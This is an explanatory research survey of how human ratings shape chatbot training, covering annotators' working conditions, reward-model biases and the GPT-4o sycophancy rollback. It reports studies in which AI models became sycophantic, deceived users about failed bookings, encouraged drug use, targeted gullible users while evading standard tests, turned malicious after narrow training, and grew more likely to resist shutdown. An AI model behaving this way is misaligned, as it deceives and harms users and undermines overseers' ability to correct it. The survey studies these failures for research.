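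Other annotators know the client. The Nation (2025) reports that the contractor GlobalLogic assigns workers to support Google's engineers on projects including the Gemini chatbot. The Guardian interviewed some of these raters for a September 2025 report, which Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. One, a technical writer from Texas, first heard of the work from a recruiter offering a vaguely titled writing job. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes a rater from the same report who had no idea where the work was going, "how it was being used or to what end". A rater can know that Google is the customer without knowing whether a particular score will train Gemini or only measure its performance.

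Recruiters sometimes state a purpose too general to be useful. According to Nieman Lab, a recruiter from the training company Outlier told the journalist Carla McCanna that she would be training models "to optimize accuracy and efficiency". That goal would not help an annotator decide whether to rate a short answer with one small error above a long one with none.

Annotators may never find out what came of their work. In a television writer's account of several annotation jobs, extracted in Longreads (2026), the rating software would disappear one day, followed by the project's chat channel and shared documents, and nobody explained why. A worker who has lost access to the project and never knew the client can't try out the finished model.

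Some raters predict one effect of their work. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* relays a WIRED report of allegations that GlobalLogic is using its human raters to train a system that could replace them. A rater who believed this would have a motive to give poor labels, but the report contains no evidence that any rater did so.

All this testimony comes from people who were willing to talk. Many annotators have signed non-disclosure agreements, some of which forbid them to discuss the work even with family or a therapist. Tech Policy Press' *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* reports that when researchers for the labour rights group Equidem approached data labellers and content moderators in several countries, 75 of 105 workers in Colombia and 68 of 110 in Kenya declined to speak. Those who agreed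 may have been unhappier than the rest, or had less to lose. The agreements also make it harder for annotators to discuss their work with each other, which might have helped them work out what a project was for.

### Labelling for the reviewer

SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, explains that online platforms pay workers by the task, and only if the client approves the result. Annotators therefore have a reason to predict what the client's reviewer will think, and may know very well how a label will affect their pay even if they don't know how it will affect the model.

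Suppose a platform pays $2 for each approved comparison, and the reviewer approves only labels that match their own choice. An annotator thinks answer B is better but sees a 70% chance that the reviewer will prefer A. Choosing A earns $1.40 on average, compared with $0.60 for B. Choosing A to win the reviewer's approval is strategic, but it takes no knowledge of how the model learns.

Payment by the task also discourages checking. Suppose an annotator is paid $2 for each approved comparison. If each comparison takes five minutes and reviewers approve 80% of them, the annotator earns $19.20 an hour. If looking up the facts doubles the time and raises the approval rate to 95%, the annotator produces better labels but earns only $11.40 an hour. An annotator in this position might well choose the answer that merely sounds more accurate, even if the instructions put accuracy first.

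Clients design their checks on data workers with little knowledge of the people they hire. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 52 people who had commissioned data work for AI systems through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. These clients selected workers with improvised entry tests and judged the results with further checks, which ranged from reasonable to arbitrary. The exchange of information mostly favoured the clients, and they seldom asked workers what they had noticed about the data. The paper also describes clients who reject good work to get it for free. The interviews covered many kinds of data work, so they don't show how often this happens in chatbot training.

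Developers select annotators by different criteria. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper whose researchers mainly recruited the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement. Annotators who have passed an agreement test have good reason to keep asking what the researchers would choose, while those picked for speed may reasonably conclude that the company wants fast work.

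Instructions can make it harder for raters to tell what their labels are meant to train the model to do. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that assignments often begin with ambiguous instructions, and Futurism describes raters struggling with guidelines that change rapidly. If a company decides in June that answers should be shorter, the labels from May still reflect the old rule, so annotators who follow their instructions perfectly can push the model in opposite directions.

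Predicting the reviewer's judgment does no harm under Coyne's extension model, where annotators are supposed to answer as the designers would. It does more damage when the annotator is the expert. For example, a nurse who notices a wrong dosage that the reviewer is likely to miss may lose money by pointing it out.

### Why companies withhold information

The reporting gives mostly commercial reasons for the secrecy. Dzieza told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that annotators see up close what AI companies are working on and how they train their models, which the companies want to keep secret. With so many people doing the work, leaks are hard to police. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* also attributes the secrecy to clients' trade secrets. Tech Policy Press suggests a less flattering motive, that customers might object if they knew a worker in Kenya could see videos from their smart glasses or read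 what they had told a chatbot.

A company could also argue that secrecy keeps labels honest, since raters who know how their labels will count can exaggerate. None of the companies in this reporting gives that reason, and their secrecy is poorly suited to it. Ana's exaggeration depended on knowing how the system combined ratings, not who owned it. A developer could tell annotators who the client is and what the labels are for without revealing how it combines them.

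Telling annotators what their work is for would lead to little extra strategic labelling, because people who compare chatbot answers all day can already guess that they are training a chatbot. But it would matter a good deal for consent. The workers who unknowingly helped the United States military could have decided whether they wanted to without understanding machine learning, if they had known who the work was for. Telling them what their labels would change in the finished system would have been much harder, and the client may not have known that either.

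## Training results compared with what raters and developers expected

A client can find out what a set of labels does by training a model on them and testing it. Few researchers have published such a test with labels from real people, and even fewer first asked anyone to predict the result. Some of the results surprised the people who ran the training, even though they knew far more about it than annotators do.

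### Raters meet models trained on their own ratings

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on ratings of chatbot answers collected for the PRISM dataset in 2023. In September 2025, they had 530 of the original raters, from 52 countries, judge the results.

Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, unchanged. The pooled model was the same Llama after direct preference optimization on everyone's ratings. The personalised model was trained similarly but also learned a short numerical code for each rater, which it received with that person's messages. The fourth model had no extra training but received a written description of the participant.

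In each of four rounds, participants wrote an opening message, read an answer from each of four models and picked a favourite. They then chatted with all four for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

| Model | Share of first picks | Rating compared with the unchanged model (100-point scale) | Average length of first answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 |
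| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 |
| Unchanged | 22.0% | 0 | 306 |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 |

The trained models kept their advantage in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a topic the 2023 study had not assigned. The personalised model did only slightly better than the pooled one, and its lead in first picks was not quite statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on everyone's labels rather than from adapting the model to the individual.

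Length also explained some of the trained models' advantage. Raters had rewarded longer answers in 2023, and training made the models' answers longer. In the new experiment, each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of an answer being the favourite. At that rate, the trained models' 49 extra characters would raise the odds by a factor of about 1.25. The actual factors were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personalised one. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model lost much of its advantage, while the personalised model kept a significant one.

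To see what else had changed, the researchers used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, to score the answers from 1 to 10 on four traits. The trained models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy (unwarranted flattery and agreement). They also scored 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, which includes acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences, and 0.46 higher on giving specific rather than generic answers. They scored slightly lower, by 0.11, on willingness to take a position.

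Participants gave higher ratings to answers that showed more of the three traits that had increased. With length and the other traits held constant, a one-point rise in specificity was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher, compared with 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.11 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the change in each trait roughly estimates its contribution to the trained models' ratings, which was 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. By this estimate, sycophancy helped the trained models, but about half as much as specificity did.

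GPT-5.4 gave similar scores when the researchers repeated the scoring, but it could have misclassified ordinary warmth as sycophancy every time.

### Did the raters get what they wanted?

In the simplest sense, raters got what they wanted. Two years after giving the ratings, they preferred the models trained on those ratings, and said they would pay 43 cents a week more for the personalised model than for the unchanged one, though no money changed hands. Their preferences had also changed little. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the description of good AI behaviour that each had written in 2023, and 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This figure may be a little high, since people tend to stand by their own words, but fewer than half chose to edit the text, and most edits were small.

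Participants rated sycophantic answers higher, but this doesn't show that they wanted flattery. Either they liked being flattered or they mistook the flattery for something else, such as good judgment, and a blind rating can't distinguish the two. Raters often misread answers in the swapped-choice and assertiveness experiments, so the higher ratings don't amount to informed consent to a more flattering chatbot.

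Again, nobody asked the participants for a forecast. A rater who guessed that the model would become more like the highly rated answers would have been right about length and specificity, but might not have thought of flattery. The researchers could easily have tested this by asking returning raters, before they used the models, whether training on their ratings would make a chatbot wordier, more agreeable or more opinionated.

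The conversations were also short. Kirk and colleagues warn that sycophancy and relationship-seeking may serve people badly over months or years, but their experiment did not measure this. They did find that the participant and the model made each other more sycophantic within a conversation, which a person judging a single answer would not see. When a participant's message scored one point higher for sycophancy, the model's next answer scored about 0.15 points higher, and a more sycophantic answer made the participant slightly more sycophantic in turn.

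Participants nevertheless felt most comfortable with personalisation based on ratings or stated preferences. They gave it an average acceptability score of 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits. Rating answers may make people feel in control even when they can't tell what their ratings will change.

### When a reward model goes further than its raters

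The PRISM-X models amplified their raters' real tastes. A reward model can also favour features that people don't like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

A language model rewrote answers to increase one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. In one example, a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The model then rewrote the new version to remove the feature, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same kind of pairs.

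On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half the pairs. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

The training data favoured jargon only slightly. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when just one of the two answers used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry weight of only 0.18. The reward models often preferred the jargon, while the new judges disliked it. The judges had not labelled the training data, so part of this gap may come from differences between them and the original raters. Rewriting may also have made the jargon easier to notice.

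Reward models disagreed with people about lists in only about 15% of pairs, and they chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, though not always in the same pairs. Commercial language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with such judges could therefore get a more flattering model than the raters' labels would have produced.

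Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding comparisons in which the losing answer had more of the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement about lists and sycophancy rose by four or five percentage points because the correction went too far. Developers can make this kind of repair without the raters' help once they have identified the unwanted feature.

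### How three headings became 81

A model that learns exactly the feature the labels favour may still take it much further than any answer the raters saw. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with the number of bold headings in an answer. They started with a small Llama model that averaged 5.9 headings per answer, then trained copies of it in different ways.

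| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings to three | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with three headings to another with three | 6.1 |

A model that learned to prefer three headings to two turned nearly every word into a heading. The researchers constructed the labels without raters, but a person who thought three headings looked about right would have given the same labels.

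This can follow from the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose an answer's score is a weight w times its number of headings. An answer with three headings then scores w more than one with two, and training increases w to make the preferred answer more probable. At w = 2, the formula gives the answer with three headings an 88% chance of being preferred. But an answer with 80 headings now scores 160, while one with three scores 6, because no comparison in the data counts against having more than three. To teach the model to stop at three, raters would have needed to see pairs in which one answer had too many headings, and developers choose the pairs.

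The same extrapolation can be useful. Geng and colleagues used comparisons between answers from models weaker than the one they were training. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the better answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it on the comparisons instead raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

Geng and colleagues then tried this on a larger scale with Tülu 3, a model whose developers publish their training methods. The original recipe used answers from large models and quality scores from GPT-4o, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and always marked the larger model's answer as better. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks.

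So raters may be able to improve a model that already writes better than anything they are comparing, as long as they can tell which of two answers is better. This would help people oversee capable models. It also means raters can't predict the result by imagining more answers like the ones they picked. The PRISM-X models changed much less than the heading model, and their first answers were only 16% longer than the unchanged model's.

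### Training on the approval of simulated users

Headings are harmless, but a model can extrapolate from approval in the same way. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Language models played users who were talking to a therapist, booking tickets, asking for advice about a risky habit or discussing politics. A model rated each conversation from the user's point of view. The researchers gave a thumbs-up to the top sixteenth of conversations and a thumbs-down to the bottom sixteenth, trained the chatbot on those labels, and repeated the process.

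The chatbots learned to encourage heroin use in therapy conversations and to tell customers that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the simulated users were gullible enough to reward such behaviour, the chatbots learned to recognise them and behaved normally with almost everyone else. In a real product, the other 98% of users could correctly predict how the chatbot would treat them without knowing how it treated the rest.

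Filtering the labels did not reliably help. In one version, another language model removed harmful conversations before training. The therapy chatbot still became extremely harmful, apparently because it had learned from the remaining conversations that slightly worse advice earned higher ratings. With a filter in place, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but started talking customers out of making them.

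Simulated users are a poor guide to how often this would happen with real ones. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate their participants. GPT-4o's messages averaged 3.41 out of 10 for sycophancy, while the participants' averaged 1.18. Even after reading a participant's conversations, it identified their favourite model only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The experiments by Williams and colleagues are therefore better evidence of what training on approval can do if some users reward the wrong things than of how often it would happen. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change in the models' behaviour.

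### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to train its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it later withdrew because the model flattered people. The company knew which training signals it was using and how much weight each had, and it could test the finished model before release. It expected a "fairly subtle update" and did not announce it in advance.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The company said the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

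OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so they don't show how much the ratings contributed.

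An invented example shows how a change in weights could have this effect. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score by 1 point on the primary signal and raises it by 3 points on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, flattery changes the total by −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, and training discourages it. At 30%, with the same clicks from users, the change is −0.7 + 0.9 = +0.2, and training encourages it.

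OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem after training. The model generally did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of these testers explicitly flagged it and no test before launch tracked it. OpenAI gave the positive user results more weight than the testers' concerns, and later said this was "the wrong call".

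The trial with users was a weak check for flattery because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win thumbs-ups by flattering users would do well in both the training and the trial. The testers had a better chance of noticing the problem because they were asking whether the model behaved as it should. OpenAI has since said it will let concerns like theirs block a launch even when the metrics are good.

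### A result that researchers did not expect

With the GPT-4o update, developers missed a known risk, whereas emergent misalignment surprised even specialists. Betley, Tan and colleagues gave it this name in *Emergent Misalignment*. It is the effect mentioned at the start, in which a model trained to write insecure code turns malicious in unrelated ways.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described two controls in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. When the team trained the model on secure code instead, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for a security class. The insecure code could be the same whether or not the user asked for it, so a person reading it could not have predicted the result without considering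 what the request implied about the model's motives.

Evans also said that the team ran "a little survey", asking people to predict the result without telling them that it was surprising. The respondents did not expect it, but Evans gave no numbers, so the survey is limited evidence. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the version published in the journal Nature, says that nobody had predicted this kind of behaviour, as far as its authors know.

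The team that discovered emergent misalignment nearly missed it. In *finding emergent misalignment*, one of the researchers recalls treating the insecure-code experiment as a low priority. The effect was clear with 6,000 training examples but very weak with 2,000, so a smaller dataset would probably have hidden it.

Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had produced a similar result by accident. It had trained models to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that its staff could measure what an unrestricted model was capable of. The models turned out to have somewhat malicious tendencies of their own. Anthropic used the models only internally.

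Later work has made the effect look less simple. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to cure misaligned models, but differences in answer length largely explained the apparent cure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), training a model on a dataset of aesthetic preferences made 5.9% of its coherent answers count as misaligned, about the same rate as other researchers had found after training on malicious code. Either training on harmless tastes can also cause misalignment, or the usual test counts too much as misalignment. Both possibilities make forecasting harder, because a forecaster has to predict both what the model will do and what the test will count as misalignment.

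### Putting forecasters to the test

In 2026, researchers began to score such forecasts properly. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues used automated searches to build 6,575 small training datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated way (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026). One contains everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism by apologising repeatedly.

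Ye and colleagues then gave 25 machine learning researchers a sample of 64 datasets. Each person read nine and predicted which one of eight listed behaviours training on each dataset would cause. Four failed an attention check, which left 21 people and 168 predictions. Many datasets caused several of the behaviours, so Ye and colleagues scored the answers in two ways.

| What counted as correct | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | Guessing |
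|---|---|---|---|
| Any listed behaviour that the dataset caused | 63% | 86% | 50% |
| Only the behaviour it was built to cause | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |

The researchers did slightly better than chance, and the difference is probably not luck. But about 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist being shut down, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored higher than the researchers on the first measure. Giving this answer also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score considerably, so its lead on the stricter measure is more convincing than its result on the first.

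These datasets were harder than average by design, because the search favoured ones whose effects AI models failed to predict. The researchers scored 24 points above chance on the datasets that were easiest for AI models, and only 5 points above chance on the hardest. They also worked quickly, spending a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset. But Ye and colleagues cite a case from practice, a set of business-skills data that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After the model's release, the data turned out to have made it more dishonest.

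AI models did much worse on a different test. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked them for the probability that training a given model on a given dataset would increase a given fault, such as deception or sycophancy. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means the forecaster gave every fault that appeared a higher probability than every fault that didn't. Leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly. Models that forecast the effects of their own training scored 0.45.

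Every dataset in Ye and colleagues' study changed something about the model, and the forecaster only had to say what. Chen and colleagues included harmless datasets, and the fault appeared in only about 22% of test cases, so their forecasters also had to judge whether anything would change. A developer screening new data, or a rater wondering about a label, is in a position closer to that of Chen and colleagues' forecasters.

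Chen and colleagues got better forecasts by breaking the question into parts. One AI model read the dataset and rated how strongly it encouraged the fault in question and how strongly it encouraged misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often the fault had appeared in earlier training runs and how often the target model already showed it. This system scored 0.80. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four pieces of information, it ranked the cases almost as well (0.785), though its probabilities were less accurate. The model had evidently lacked information more than the ability to use it. Some of that information came from the results of earlier training, which annotators never see.

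The system has a limited record. It predicted how models would answer multiple-choice questions after training on 1,000 examples. When the researchers used it to remove suspicious examples from real training data, models usually gave fewer bad answers to those questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear. Another 2026 study, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, had Claude predict how training a model on one trait would shift its other traits. Claude's predictions correlated with the results at only about 0.21 to 0.35.

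All of these forecasts concerned examples for a model to imitate, not ratings or comparisons, whose effects could be harder to predict. Ye and colleagues cite work in which researchers made models favor a particular animal or adopt an evil persona just by selecting which comparisons from an existing dataset to train on. The answers in Geng and colleagues' comparisons had two or three headings, so anyone who inspected them would have had little reason to expect 81 from the trained model.

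## Trials of tools that show people what their feedback teaches

Software that estimates what a model will learn might warn raters about surprises like Geng and colleagues' 81 headings. Such a tool helps only if it describes the learner correctly and people label or predict better after seeing its output. Most of the research tests only one of these conditions.

### From 4,096 numbers to ten named preferences

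Wojtowicz and colleagues ran the most direct trial. Their method, called weights to words, addresses the problem that a choice, like the student's choice of Brown University, has far too many possible explanations. A language model lists the explanations a person would find reasonable, and the method then links each one to the numbers the learner uses.

1. Software picks 100 pairs of options, such as films. Some pairs are similar and others very different.
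2. A language model writes five reasons to choose each option in a pair, about 1,000 reasons in all.
3. The language model groups the reasons into themes and condenses them into a short list of dimensions. Each has a name and a description of its two ends. "Emotional depth", for example, runs from *Meet the Spartans* to *The Color Purple*.
4. For each dimension, the language model judges many pairs of options and decides which has more of it. A Bradley–Terry model turns these verdicts into a score for every option.
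5. A regression finds the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best predicts the scores on each dimension.

The learner then represents the difference between two films with ten scores and estimates one weight for each. It can't attribute a choice to alphabetical order, because that isn't one of the ten. For the same reason, it can't learn a real preference that the list leaves out.

### How a person's corrections enter the estimate

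After each choice, the participant sees three statements about the dimensions on which the two options differ most, such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity". The wording depends on the size of the difference and follows a five-level scale, which for films runs from "prefer to skip" to "love". One version of the interface lets the participant confirm or remove each statement, while the other lets them move it to any of the five levels.

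The statements reflect only the latest choice. A person who has picked ten comedies and then one sad drama might read that they love emotional depth. A label's effect on a model also depends on what the model has already learned, which the display doesn't show.

Each level stands for a number. The program averages these numbers for each dimension over all the times it appeared, and counts a removed statement as zero. If "like" were worth 0.5 and "love" 1, a person who confirmed "like" twice and "love" once and removed two other statements would get an average of 0.4. The program rescales these averages to match the overall size of the weights it would estimate from the choices alone. It then looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

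error on the choices + (λ/2) × (size of the weights)² + (μ/2) × (distance from the corrections)²

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry error. The second penalizes large weights, and μ in the third sets how strongly the corrections affect the learner.

Suppose ten of the film pairs a participant sees differ only by one unit of action, and the participant picks the film with more action eight times. Ignoring λ, the choices alone give action a weight of 1.39, so the model predicts that the participant will pick the film with more action 80% of the time. Now suppose the participant removed every statement about action, so the corrections point to a weight of zero. With μ at 2, the weight falls to 0.68 and the prediction to 66%. With μ at 0.1, they fall only to 1.31 and 79%.

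### Results for dilemmas and films

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. About a third only made choices, a third also confirmed or removed statements, and a third adjusted the levels. To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted a model to 19 of a person's choices, used it to predict the remaining one, and repeated this for every choice.

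| What the model used | What they compared it with | Change in accuracy, dilemmas (percentage points) | Change in accuracy, films (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and ten named dimensions | Choices and ten random combinations of the 4,096 numbers | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| The same, plus statements confirmed or removed | Choices and named dimensions only | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| The same, plus adjusted levels | Choices and named dimensions only | +2.3 | +2.6 |

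Every change except the −0.7 was statistically significant. A gain of 4.5 points is about one more correct prediction in each person's 20 choices.

The largest gains, in the first row, required no human corrections, but they were measured against a weak baseline. The model predicted about as well, or slightly worse, when the researchers replaced the named dimensions with the ten combinations of numbers that capture the most variation among the options. The main advantage of the named dimensions is that people can read them.

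The gains from corrections also depend on tuning. For the table, the researchers chose λ and μ after the experiment by testing values on other participants. At the values used in the live interface, confirming or removing statements added only 1.8 points for dilemmas and 0.1 for films, and adjusting levels added 1.1 and 0.5. Only the 1.8-point gain was significant. The live settings gave the corrections too much weight. A developer who asks people what their choices meant therefore still has to find out how much weight to give their answers. The best setting differed between films and dilemmas, and Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 50 people for each new topic.

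Corrections helped less as the model saw more choices, so they might be more useful to a chatbot user who clicks a rating button twice a month than to an annotator who submits hundreds of comparisons.

### Feeling understood

At the end of the session, participants who had made corrections compared two profiles of their preferences, one that used the corrections and one that ignored them. They preferred the corrected profile in both experiments, about twice as strongly for films as for dilemmas. They also judged a prediction from the corrected model more accurate than one from the uncorrected model. But the corrections had not improved accuracy for people who confirmed or removed statements about films.

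So people can feel better understood by a model even when it predicts their choices no more accurately. They may have recognised their own edits. Someone who removed "You love action intensity" from their profile will probably prefer a profile that doesn't mention it, even if they keep choosing action films.

The profile might also have been right about people's general tastes, which the test didn't measure. The test asked which film people would rather watch "right now", and someone who loves serious drama can be in the mood for a comedy. With moral dilemmas, a person might remove an inference that did influence their choice, because they don't want a model to act on it. In that case, a model that predicts the choice less well may be closer to what the person wants.

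A developer who tests a transparency tool by asking users whether they like it could easily be misled, because users may approve of a profile even if the model does not behave as it describes.

The trial was also very different from chatbot training. Each preference model consisted of ten weights estimated from one person's choices, and was used only to predict that person's choices. Nobody retrained a language model or combined corrections from different people. The participants made no forecasts, so the experiments don't show whether seeing dozens of inferences helped them learn what their next choice would teach the model.

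Wojtowicz and colleagues also produced 15 dimensions for chatbot answers, including conciseness, structure and sustainability, but tested them without participants. These dimensions captured about 6% of the variation among answers, compared with about 15% for films and for dilemmas. Raters who saw only these dimensions could miss much of what distinguishes two answers, though some of what they missed may not affect anyone's preference.

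### Teaching raters the algorithm's rule

Developers can also change how people label instead of changing the learner. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues did this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A van loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these scores, then watched pairs of short paths and chose one from each pair.

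There are two usual assumptions about how people choose, which Dandekar and colleagues also discuss. In this game, one is that people prefer the path with the higher score so far, and the other is that they prefer the path that reflects better decisions, meaning a higher possible final score.

Suppose the van starts six moves from its destination. Path A spends three moves driving away and picks up a coin, so its score so far is −3 + 1 = −2. The van is now nine moves away and can finish with at most −2 − 9 + 50 = 39. Path B spends three moves driving toward the destination. Its score so far is −3, but the van can finish with −3 − 3 + 50 = 44. The first rule favours A and the second favours B. If a person picks B because it can finish with a higher score, but the algorithm is built on the first rule, it will wrongly assign something in those three moves a higher value than a coin.

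Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways to move people toward each rule. The table shows how many choices agreed with the rule, first for a control group and then for the group they tried to influence.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Agreement with "score so far" | Agreement with "best possible final score" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number for each path | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
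| Trained people to use the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained people, then switched to a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, because it requires the true scores that the algorithm is meant to learn, but the other methods are practical. For the last row, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The groups in the last three rows were tiny, and the significance tests treat each choice as a separate observation, which may understate how much the results depended on who took part.

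The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a question designed to promote one rule made people's choices fit a different rule significantly better. This happened even though the researchers had chosen their questions carefully and knew exactly what each algorithm assumed.

In most of the comparisons, closer agreement with the rule led the algorithm to learn scores that made the van drive almost perfectly more often. But the algorithm learned worse from people trained to use the score so far than from the control group, even though the trained people followed the rule much more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rule itself, which can fail to identify the right scores. For example, adding two points to every move doesn't change the difference between two equally long paths, so comparing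 such paths can't rule out the added points. But the van would then gain a point per move and would do best to drive around forever.

### Informing raters or disciplining them

The training taught people something about the second of the three questions a rater faces, which is what the learner will infer from a label. A rater who knows that the learner will treat a label as a report of the score so far can at least avoid giving a misleading one. But participants learned this as a rule for choosing between paths, not as a fact about an algorithm. They heard that the better path is always the one with the higher score, practised with corrections, and then answered the question "which path has the highest score so far?", so they were no longer reporting a preference.

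How much the training overrode people's own judgment depended on the rule they were taught. People rated how often they agreed with what they had learned on a scale from 1 to 7. Those trained to use the score so far gave an average of 4.2, and those trained to use the best possible final score gave 6.3. The second group seems to have learned to apply a standard it already accepted more consistently, which is closer to informing people than to overriding their judgment. If the control group shows how people judge without training, the first group learned to set aside its own standard about a quarter of the time or more.

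The control group's results also suggest an easier solution. Without any training, 68.8% of its choices agreed with the best possible final score and 53.7% with the score so far. A developer could improve the match by 15 percentage points by changing what the algorithm assumes instead of training the raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge the appeal of better models of people, but argue that some gap will always remain and that developers may want a particular rule because it is easier to compute with.

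Disciplining raters does little harm under Coyne's extension model, but it is harder to defend when the purpose is to learn the raters' own views. The choice between these rules currently matters less for chatbots, because most chatbot training compares single answers and the rules differ only over a sequence of steps. It would matter more for agents that carry out long tasks.

### Fifteen minutes on how a recommender works

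Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tested what happens when people are taught how a learner works and can then use the learner as they like. They built an internet radio service that let listeners rate songs, say what was wrong with one ("too mellow"), or give general guidelines such as a preference for garage rock. Sixty-two people used it for five days. All had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and about half had another 15 minutes on how the system worked, including how it used the words people write about artists to find similar ones.

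The researchers then gave everyone six multiple-choice questions. In each, people chose which of four actions would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more artists like The Beatles. This comes unusually close to testing foresight, since people had to work out which feedback would have a given effect. Those who had received the explanation did significantly better, both straight after the lesson and five days later.

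Using the system did not make up for the lack of an explanation, as neither group's average score changed significantly over the five days. Yet the people without the explanation became more confident that they understood the system, rising from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, level with the people who had received it. Chatbot users who have clicked rating buttons for years may likewise be sure of theories they have never had a chance to check.

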